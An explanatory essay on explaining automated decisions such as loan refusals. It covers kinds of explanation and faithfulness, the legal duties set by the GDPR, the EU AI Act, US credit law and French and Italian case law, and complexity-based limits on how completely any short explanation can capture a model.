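# Explaining Automated Decisions: Technical Limits and the Standards Set for Humans and Machines

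## What counts as explaining a decision

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies now make many *automated decisions* about people, meaning decisions that a computer system makes or largely determines. Laws in several countries require these organisations to explain the results, and many people think they should do so even where no law applies. How far they can comply depends partly on the technology and partly on what "explain" means. People use the word for several different things, so a bank may give a customer one kind of explanation when the customer wanted another.

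### One refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. She reports an income of $40,000 a year, debts of $12,000 and three missed payments in the past two years. From her file, the bank's model calculates a score of 0.73, which is the estimated probability that she will repay in full. The bank lends only to applicants who score at least 0.80, so it turns her down, and she asks why.

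An engineer could answer that the model multiplied the numbers in her file by a long list of stored values, added up the results, repeated this through several layers and arrived at 0.73, which is less than 0.80. This is a *mechanistic explanation*, an account of the internal process that actually produced the decision.

A loan officer would more likely say that the applicant has missed three payments and owes almost a third of a year's income. This is a *reason-giving explanation*. It cites the considerations for a decision, as people do when asked why they made it. The head of lending might skip both kinds of explanation and argue that the bank loses money on applicants who score below 0.80, and that the model predicts repayment better than the loan officers it replaced. That is a *justification*, an argument that the decision was right or permitted, however it was made.

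An explanation can describe how a decision was computed, give a reason the person affected can recognise, or justify the decision, and it can do any one of these without the others. When a bank's model refuses a loan, a printout of the arithmetic describes the mechanism completely, but it gives the applicant no reason she could recognise and no argument that the refusal was fair. The loan officer can cite missed payments without knowing how the model works, and may be wrong about what moved the score. Even if he is right, the refusal may be unjustified, for example because the bank lost two of the payments.

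Using a system can also be justified without explaining its individual decisions. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, give the example of an automatic landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. Its record is a reason to use the system, but doesn't explain any of its landings. They add that such evidence cannot be used to assign blame or innocence in a particular case, which is a serious limit for someone whose complaint is about one loan.

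Philosophers make similar distinctions about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. A good reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity, but the ministers may have passed it because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The tax would then be defensible even though the motive was not. Defending the tax by citing child obesity would hide why the ministers passed it, and disclosing their motive would not help justify it.

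Writers on automated decisions do not all define "explanation" the same way. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites a definition that distinguishes explanation, which is about how a system arrived at its prediction, from justification, which is about why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a paper on legal reason-giving, treats explanation as part of justification and uses "reason-giving" to cover both. The differences matter in practice because a rule that requires "an explanation" may let a bank choose whichever meaning is easiest to satisfy.

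### Models that people can follow, and models they cannot

The bank could have reached 0.73 with a scorecard that starts every applicant at 1.00, then subtracts 0.04 for each missed payment and 0.05 for each tenth of a year's income owed. It subtracts 0.12 for her three missed payments and 0.15 for her debts, which leaves 0.73. She can check the sum herself and work out that with one missed payment instead of three, she would have scored 0.81 and got the loan. A model like this one, simple enough for a person to follow directly, is called an *interpretable model*.

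Someone at the bank wrote that scorecard, chose the figure of 0.04 and can defend it or change it, but nobody writes the rules of a neural network. Engineers choose the network's size and training procedure, then train it on records of past loans. The network produces a score for each record, and a training program compares that score with what the borrower later did. The program then adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, to make the error slightly smaller. After many rounds the scores are accurate, though nobody has decided how much a missed payment should count. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies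 language models at Harvard, compares the work to gardening, because a gardener can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how the plant works.

Publishing the weights would not help the applicant much. She could in principle redo the whole calculation, get 0.73, and still not know what in her file had led to her rejection. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) gives the example of the number 0.42 at neuron 456, which nobody can interpret because earlier calculations have mixed the original inputs together. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. OpenAI's researchers got further by training small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. In one of these, they isolated the few connections that determine whether a piece of text in computer code should close with a single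 or a double quotation mark. Those connections could do the task with the rest of the model removed, and the model failed at it without them. A person can read this mechanistic explanation, but it covers only the choice of a quotation mark, and large parts of even these small models remained uninterpreted.

An *opaque model*, or black box, is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow even with full access to it. A scorecard that the bank keeps secret is not a black box in this sense, because the applicant could follow it once a court ordered its release. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call such secrecy deliberate opacity. They argue that companies and agencies often defend it by citing trade secrets, or the risk that applicants will game the system, when they are really protecting themselves. *Practical Judgment, Virtue,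 and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates systems that are opaque in practice, to users who lack the skill to examine them, from systems that are opaque in principle, which no human, including their developers, may be able to understand. On its account, virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways, at least in core aspects of how it works.

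### Whether the explanation is true to the model

Suppose the bank uses a neural network and sends a letter that cites the missed payments. A person or a second program produced that reason after the decision, which makes it a *post hoc explanation*. The letter would sound just as plausible if the network had in fact relied on her postcode.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it represents what the model did. Faithfulness also applies to a person's account of her own decision. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, for instance when a judge believes unfaithful reasons given for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

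They also warn against judging faithfulness by how well people perform when given an explanation. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

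*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If missed payments decided the application, someone who has read the letter should be better at predicting the outcome for a similar applicant who never missed one. Other tests remove information and measure how the output changes. These tests can disagree, and the scorecard is simple enough to show how.

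One explanation of the 0.73 score is "missed payments". Removing the missed payments raises the score to 0.85 and the bank lends, so the refusal did depend on them. Removing the debts instead raises the score to 0.88 and the bank lends again, so the missed payments alone were not enough to produce a refusal. The explanation therefore does well on a test of *comprehensiveness*, which measures how much the output depends on the factors cited, and badly on a test of *sufficiency*, which measures whether those factors alone support the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare these two tests with a third and show that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, faithfulness is still a meaningful requirement, but it leaves some choices open, and whoever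 runs the test has to justify those choices for the setting, such as the notices that American lenders send to people they refuse.

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, rather than treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. They compare strictly faithful interpretation to a unicorn. An explanation shorter than the model must leave something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input for which the explanation is wrong.

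A *local explanation* covers a single decision, while a *global explanation* covers a system's behaviour on all inputs. The scorecard is its own global explanation because its three lines determine every applicant's result. Local explanations can differ between applicants under the same model. For example, an applicant who has no missed payments but owes half a year's income scores 0.75, and only his debts count against him. With an opaque model, a bank may be able to give a reasonable explanation of one refusal without having a global explanation.

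### Four people who ask why

The applicant wants to know whether to challenge the decision or change something and try again. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists both purposes and adds that she should learn whom to contact for a human review. A useful answer is short and specific to her case. It would also tell her which changes to her file would have led to a different result, a type of explanation that *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) labels "How to be That".

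If she appeals, the judge needs to know whether the bank used a forbidden factor and whether it treated similar applicants alike, and is less interested in how she might improve her score. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that an investigator can often answer the judge's questions without opening the model. If the investigator reruns her file with only her race changed and the result changes too, race played a part. The researchers therefore insist that explanation is not the same as transparency. A court does not need to trace the flow of bits through a machine, just as it does not need to trace the signals through a loan officer's neurons.

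The engineer wants to know how the model works internally because she has to repair it. Demichelis retells a well-known case in which an image classifier learned to treat snow as the sign of a wolf because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. An engineer who suspects a similar fault in a credit model needs technical detail that would be useless to the applicant.

A letter about one loan is of little use to the supervisor, the official who oversees the bank and is responsible for a million loans. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial regulation, describes a worry that a model nobody understands may underprice risk or discriminate unlawfully for years before anyone notices. The supervisor therefore needs global information: the model's assumptions and limits, the results of independent tests, and error rates. Cofone and Strandburg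 would have officials look especially at how error rates differ across social groups, and demand further disclosure where the differences are large.

Other lists group people differently. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) puts judges, regulators and auditors together and has a separate category for the human operator, such as a loan officer who must approve or stop each output. Whichever list is used, a good answer for one person can be worthless to another, a point that *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) makes about developers, users and courts. Official definitions differ in the same way. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, American financial regulators define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, whereas the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it by what the people affected can understand.

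### The argument about double standards

The loan officer has so far escaped questioning. Had he refused the applicant himself, the bank would probably have accepted "too many missed payments" from him and left it there, even though psychologists have found that people often misreport why they decided as they did. Asking for more explanation from a machine than from a person making the same decision is a *double standard*, a term that leaves open whether the difference is justified. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. In the form that matters here, the argument runs as follows:

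1. Some demands for explanation ask for an account of a decision that is complete, faithful and understandable.
2. Complex models cannot supply such an account.
3. People cannot supply one either.
4. Like decisions should meet like standards.
5. So those who make such demands should relax them, or make them of people as well.

It can be called the *equal-opacity argument*, after the claim that human decisions are as opaque as those of machines. The two options in the conclusion have very different consequences. Under one, the bank need only send the applicant a short list of factors. Under the other, the loan officer too must give a full account of his own judgment, which by premise 3 he cannot do.

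Each premise has its critics. Doshi-Velez and colleagues dispute premise 1, finding that when the law requires an explanation from a person, it typically requires only whether and how certain factors affected the outcome, which is much less than a complete account. They also reject the view behind premise 2 that AI systems are indecipherable, and think machines can generally meet this more modest requirement. Cofone and Strandburg likewise call technical opacity "often overstated", though the disclosures they have in mind are also far from complete. Some philosophers respond to premise 3 that people tend to hold themselves to the reasons they have given, so those reasons are a guide to their conduct even when their introspection is poor.

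Premise 4 has drawn the most direct criticism. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this settles the matter. He argues that the hidden processes in human heads are fairly stable and similar from person to person, while those in AI systems vary widely, change fast and may produce choices that no human would make. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) observes that people already demand far more justification from one another when the stakes are high, which makes it hard to say which decisions are alike. Unlike Hill, Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend similar standards of explanation for humans and AI systems for now, though they allow that a different standard for AI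 may make sense later.

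## What laws require to be explained

The equal-opacity argument starts from the claim that some people demand a complete, faithful and understandable account of a decision. Laws are a good place to look for such demands because courts and regulators can enforce them. Most of the laws below require much less, and they differ on what an organisation should do when its model is too complex to explain.

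### What the GDPR promises

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A bank or public body can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the outcome, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

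Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right of access, which lets them find out what an organisation does with their data. Under paragraph 1(h), someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Recital 71 goes further, listing a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision. But recitals are part of the introduction to an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, and a recital cannot create a right by itself.

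Lawyers argued for years about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, pointed out that lawmakers had mentioned the explanation of individual decisions only in a recital. They argued that the binding articles required only a general description of how a system works. It was also unclear what the GDPR meant by "meaningful" information. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require useful information and the Romanian version requires relevant information, while the Spanish and Polish versions emphasize that the information should be important.

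### The ten-euro phone contract

The case that settled whether the right to an explanation exists began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rates people's creditworthiness, had assessed her automatically and found that she could not be relied on to pay. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough.

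The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had calculated the score. Equal weights don't show whether a particular address or date of birth counted for or against her. The company provided nothing more after losing, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had received the information she was entitled to. She then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

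The Vienna court also noticed that, according to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, yet the actual profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The company may have explained a different calculation from the one that lost her the contract. If so, the explanation was plainly unfaithful, and CK had no way to prove it.

To find out what the company should hand over, the court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

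- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value assigned to her for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example if everybody in their thirties counts alike.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the rest was accurate. A list like this would work well for the loan scorecard described earlier, but for a neural network "the formula" would mean all of the weights.

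In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the GDPR required this much. Before answering, the CJEU ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender or other business draws strongly on the score. Without that ruling, a scoring company could have said that the phone operator made the decision, and the operator could have said that it did not know how the score was calculated.

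The CJEU answered the Vienna court on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result. It reasoned from the purpose of the GDPR that nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. CK could therefore require the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

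The judges did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. According to paragraph 59, a company cannot meet its duty merely by sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complete mechanistic explanation would therefore fail the test. Under paragraph 61, complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain.

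Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. The loan applicant's sum with one missed payment instead of three was an example. A bank can check such a statement by changing the file and running the model again, even if nobody understands the model.

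The judgment leaves some doubt about how much a company must explain. A counterfactual describes how the result depends on the data, while "the procedure and principles actually applied" sounds closer to a description of the mechanism. The judges clearly meant the words "actually applied" to matter. If the Vienna court confirms that two different calculations existed, the company must explain the one that led to the refusal, and why its result differed from the one CK received. But paragraph 61 sets a modest goal, which is to let a person understand which of her data the company used. Paragraphs 61 and 62 together suggest that the judges wanted the shortest explanation that would let CK fight the refusal. However, paragraph 62 says only what the Vienna court "could" find, so another national court might ask for more.

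CK got only part of what she needed to check the company's account. She can verify her personal data under a different part of Article 15. But if a company believes that the rest contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much she may see. An Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever a trade secret was at risk, and the CJEU found it incompatible with the GDPR. A person in CK's position may therefore receive a short explanation while an official examines the formula on her behalf. This arrangement is sensible if the official has the time and skill to do the work.

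The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) warned that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. This matters for explanations because Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions that Article 22 covers. An early compromise draft in the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, appeared to drop the change, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until they reach an agreement and adopt it, the existing Article 22 applies.

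### The right in the AI Act

If a loan officer considers each case and signs each refusal, the bank can say that Article 22 does not apply because the decision was not "solely" automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these cases, because it applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person takes them. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, which include many used in hiring, education, policing, migration, courts and access to essential services such as credit.

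Under the AI Act, a person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, meaning the organisation using the AI system, must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. That wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, does not require the deployer to explain how the model works internally.

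It also leaves open what a "main element" is. A bank could tell the applicant that its model estimated her chance of repaying, that the estimate fell below the bank's limit and that a loan officer reviewed the result. She would know the role of the system, and perhaps the main elements of the decision, but not what in her file had lowered the estimate. The bank could instead tell her that missed payments and debts lowered it. That would help her more, and the bank would have to find out whether they actually had.

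In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues for a demanding reading of Article 86 of the AI Act. It says the CJEU's judgment on the GDPR should guide the interpretation, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both exist to protect fundamental rights. The argument from shared wording is reasonable. BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. This goes well beyond the text, since Article 86 covers only the explanation of an individual decision, and someone would have to audit the system to discover most of these breaches. BEUC itself asks for official guidelines, and for clearer legislation if the guidelines are not enough.

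Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply when another EU law already grants the same right. BEUC notes that a person who can get an explanation under the GDPR has to use the GDPR. Article 86 will therefore matter most when a human makes the final decision and relies on a model to some extent.

Article 86 of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with most of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, moving them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept its date, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026.

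It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 of the AI Act yet. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. If an applicant invoked Article 86 today, the text would support both sides. The applicant could point to Annex III, which names credit scoring, and the bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

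Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed rules start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, this exempts the bank from Article 86 as well, so it could keep using an old credit model for years without having to give anyone an explanation under the AI Act. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

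### When the model is too complex to explain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows for complexity by limiting the duty to explain. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, including systems that screen loan applications, must plan how to explain a system's results, the main criteria behind them and the general nature of its training data, but only as far as this is technically feasible. Under the Act's statement of principles, the people affected should receive a clear and meaningful explanation within what is technically and reasonably possible.

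This rule takes account of the technology's limits and doesn't push companies to invent explanations they cannot support. But the harder a company's model is to understand, the less the company has to explain. A bank that replaces its scorecard with a neural network reduces its duty to explain, and the Act's wording gives an applicant little basis for objecting.

American credit law takes almost the opposite approach. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. Regulation B specifically prohibits telling an applicant only that she failed to reach the required score.

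In the United States, according to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the reasons must be the real ones. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if they cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

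Even so, the lender has some choice over which reasons are "principal", because the commentary accepts a comparison either with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants. The woman in the example lost 0.12 points for missed payments and 0.15 for debts. Suppose that applicants who just pass lose an average of 0.03 for missed payments and 0.16 for debts. Compared with them, she did worse only on missed payments. But if the averages for all applicants are 0.04 for missed payments and 0.03 for debts, she did worst on debts compared with that group. Even with a model of only three lines, the lender could name either factor first without misdescribing the model.

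The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In May 2022, it told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender cannot defend itself by saying it does not understand its own method. The bureau also warned that post hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. In September 2023, it told lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if that reason does not fit. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of what she buys would probably have to be more specific than "purchasing history".

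Circulars are guidance, and the bureau can withdraw them. The duty to give reasons would remain, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for complex models. A lender with an opaque model must find a way to identify the true principal reasons or use a model for which it can.

### Stricter rules for public authorities

Governments often face stronger demands than companies, partly because citizens can't take their business elsewhere. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, set out such a demand in judgment 2270 of April 2019. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to schools across the country. Some were given posts in distant provinces that did not match their preferences, and they could not find out why.

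The judges thought algorithms useful for large, repetitive procedures. But they treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in an unusual language, so the teachers had to be able to know it in full, including who had written it, how they had developed it, how it reached decisions, which priorities it applied and which data it used. The ministry also had to translate the technical formula into terms that a court could review. Nobody could understand how the ministry had assigned the posts, and the judges considered that enough to invalidate the procedure. In December 2019, the same court added that a software supplier's interest in secrecy could not prevent disclosure.

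The Italian standard requires a nearly complete explanation. The ministry could have given one for this algorithm, which matched teachers to posts using rankings and stated preferences, because people had written its rules. A neural network has no written rules to translate. If an Italian court applied the same standard to a neural network, the authority would probably lose, unless the judges accepted a less complete explanation.

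In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that allowed public authorities to take more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Senators had objected that an authority using a self-learning algorithm would give up its power to set the rules. The Council upheld the law, but on conditions. The authority must keep control of the algorithm and of how it changes, so that it can explain to the person affected, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it applied the algorithm to her. The Council therefore held that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval cannot be the sole basis for a decision about an individual.

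The scope of the ban is not obvious. It clearly covers a model that retrains itself every night on new cases with nobody checking the result. If engineers train a neural network once, freeze its weights and have an official approve it, the network no longer revises anything. But the authority would still have to explain in detail how it treated each person, which it may be unable to do if the model is opaque.

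French administrative rules also specify what "in detail" means. On request, an authority must tell a person how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters it applied to her case (with their weights, where relevant), and which operations it carried out. This list is similar to the expert's in the Vienna case. A French authority therefore has to supply, in intelligible form, much of what the CJEU did not require of a private credit agency.

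### "A full and satisfactory explanation"

The strongest well-known demand for explanation came from the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee knew that deep neural networks could not yet do this, and accepted that developers might have to delay some uses until they found an alternative.

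The committee did not say how full an explanation has to be, or whom it has to satisfy, but it seems to have wanted one that people can understand and that leaves nothing important out. That is a complete, faithful and understandable account, or very nearly one, and it matches the first premise of the equal-opacity argument better than any of the laws do. The committee cannot have meant that developers should publish everything about a system, because it also thought that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems and would often be unhelpful.

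Parliament never enacted the recommendation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead changed British law to allow most fully automated decisions, as long as organisations provide safeguards. These include information about the decision, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result.

### Which demands ask for the impossible

The rules below are ordered from least to most demanding. The American duty is hard to rank because it requires very little content, but that content must be accurate.

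| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | If the model is too complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Company offering a high-impact system, to people affected | Results, main criteria, outline of training data | Explain as far as technically feasible |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using a high-risk system, to the person affected | Role of the system, main elements of the decision | No rule |
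| US credit law | Lender, to the refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | No exception |
| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | Organisation that makes the decision or score, to the person affected | Procedure and principles actually applied, in brief | No excuse |
| Italian case law | Public authority, to the person affected and the court | Authorship, priorities, data and decision rule | Court may annul the decision |
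| French constitutional case law | Public authority, to the person affected | How the algorithm treated her, in detail | No decision by a self-revising algorithm alone |
| House of Lords committee (not law) | Whoever deploys the system, to an unspecified audience | A "full and satisfactory" account | Delay deployment |

Korean law, American law and Article 86 do not require a complete account. On the most natural reading of the CJEU's judgment, the GDPR does not require one either, since the judges rejected the complete formula as an explanation and suggested a counterfactual instead. This largely supports Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who disputed the first premise.

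Companies can comply with Article 86 and the GDPR, but both are vague about what an explanation must include. "Main elements" might mean the official grounds for a refusal or the inputs that affected the score, and "procedure and principles" might mean a few factors or a much closer description of the mechanism. A company that wants to do little will choose the less demanding reading, and the person affected will have to go to court to find out whether the law allows it. CK waited more than five years after her first court victory for the CJEU to rule.

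The French and Italian rules and the House of Lords recommendation call for a nearly complete explanation, which may be impossible to give for a large neural network. A tax office can still comply by using a formula it can explain or by letting an official decide. Such a rule in effect bans opaque models from certain uses, and the harm this does depends on how much worse the alternatives are.

The first premise of the equal-opacity argument is therefore true of a few demands, mostly on public authorities, but false of most of the law on private decisions. The argument concludes that such demands should be relaxed or extended to people. Even where the premise is true, a third option is to keep the demand and do without the machine, as the House of Lords committee was prepared to do.

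## Why no short explanation can capture a complex model completely

According to premise 2 of the equal-opacity argument, complex models cannot supply an account of a decision that is complete, faithful and understandable. The failures of current explanation methods don't prove this, because engineers may invent better ones. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that no method could succeed. Their central results are correct, but they rule out only a very demanding kind of explanation. One of them rules out almost nothing when the decision is a yes or no.

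### More rules than explanations

Suppose a bank asks each applicant ten yes-or-no questions and then lends or refuses. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, and a decision rule must assign a verdict to each. Listing the verdicts takes 1,024 bits, one per verdict. Since each verdict can be either "lend" or "refuse", there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 bits, or about 140 characters of plain text, to explain its rule. There are 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1 strings of up to that length. Even if every string completely explained a different rule, the strings would cover fewer than one rule in eight million. Almost every rule therefore has no complete explanation that short, whichever language the bank uses. With 20 questions, the table of verdicts grows to about a million bits, and with 30 to about a billion. For almost every rule, the shortest complete explanation is nearly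 as long as the table.

Trained models, however, are not arbitrary rules, because a model is useful only if what it learned from past borrowers applies to new ones, and that requires a pattern. Most of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for approving or rejecting 1,024 kinds of applicant have no pattern, so a bank that knew the verdict on 1,023 kinds still could not predict the last.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, for which there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. They set the weights at random many times and recorded which rule each network followed. Simple rules came up far more often than complicated ones. They estimated that the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, even in a version where the preference for simplicity was deliberately weakened.

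They then trained networks on half of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other half. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the rest. The networks did much better than chance when the rule was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

So the count of possible rules greatly exaggerates how hard it is to explain a model that works. But "simple" here means simple compared with a random table, and these networks were tiny. A large model could be far more regular than a random table and still take many volumes to describe. To draw conclusions about such models, researchers need a way to measure the length of the shortest complete description.

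### The length of the shortest program

The usual measure of a model's complexity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that does exactly what the model does. It depends much more on how much pattern there is than on written length. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it. For a random string of the same length, no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. The choice of programming language matters little, because a program that translates one language into another adds only a fixed number of bits.

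The loan scorecard from earlier has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, since a few lines of code reproduce it. A neural network's complexity is at most about the size of the file that stores its weights, because a program can always list them. It may be much lower, but no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every program. A compression tool may find a shorter description, but if it doesn't, one may still exist.

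Indirect evidence suggests that large language models have no short description. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter (roughly, per weight). A complete description of such a model must be at least about as long as the random material it has memorised.

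Models trained on ordinary text use some of that capacity for patterns and some for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate, based on training with invented facts, of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that models stored 2 bits per parameter when they were trained on each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when they were trained on it 100 times.

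If the lower figure holds for real text, a model with seven billion parameters contains about seven billion bits of facts. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's, so a complete explanation of the model would have to include every birthday it contains. This is a good reason to think premise 2 is true of large language models, but it also makes the premise less worrying. A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications has to explain what the model does with applications, and can leave out unrelated facts such as birthdays.

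### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to turn these ideas into theorems. He treats an AI system as a function *f* that turns inputs into outputs. An explanation is another function, *g*, which approximates *f* and is simple enough for people to understand. "Simple enough" means that the Kolmogorov complexity of *g*, written K(*g*), is at most some limit of *k* bits. Two quantities describe the trade-off:

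- The *explanation error* ε(*k*) is the smallest error that any explanation of at most *k* bits can achieve.
- The *explanation complexity* κ(δ) is the smallest number of bits with which an explanation can keep the error at or below δ.

The error can be either the average over the inputs the system is likely to receive or the largest error on any single input.

Rao's complexity gap theorem shows that any explanation *g* that is simpler than the model *f* by more than a small constant (K(*g*) < K(*f*) − *c*) gives a different output from the model on at least one input. If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, the two would be the same function, and the short program for *g* would also compute *f*. But K(*f*) is the length of the shortest program that computes *f*, so no shorter one can exist. An explanation with no errors must therefore be as complex as the model, to within that constant.

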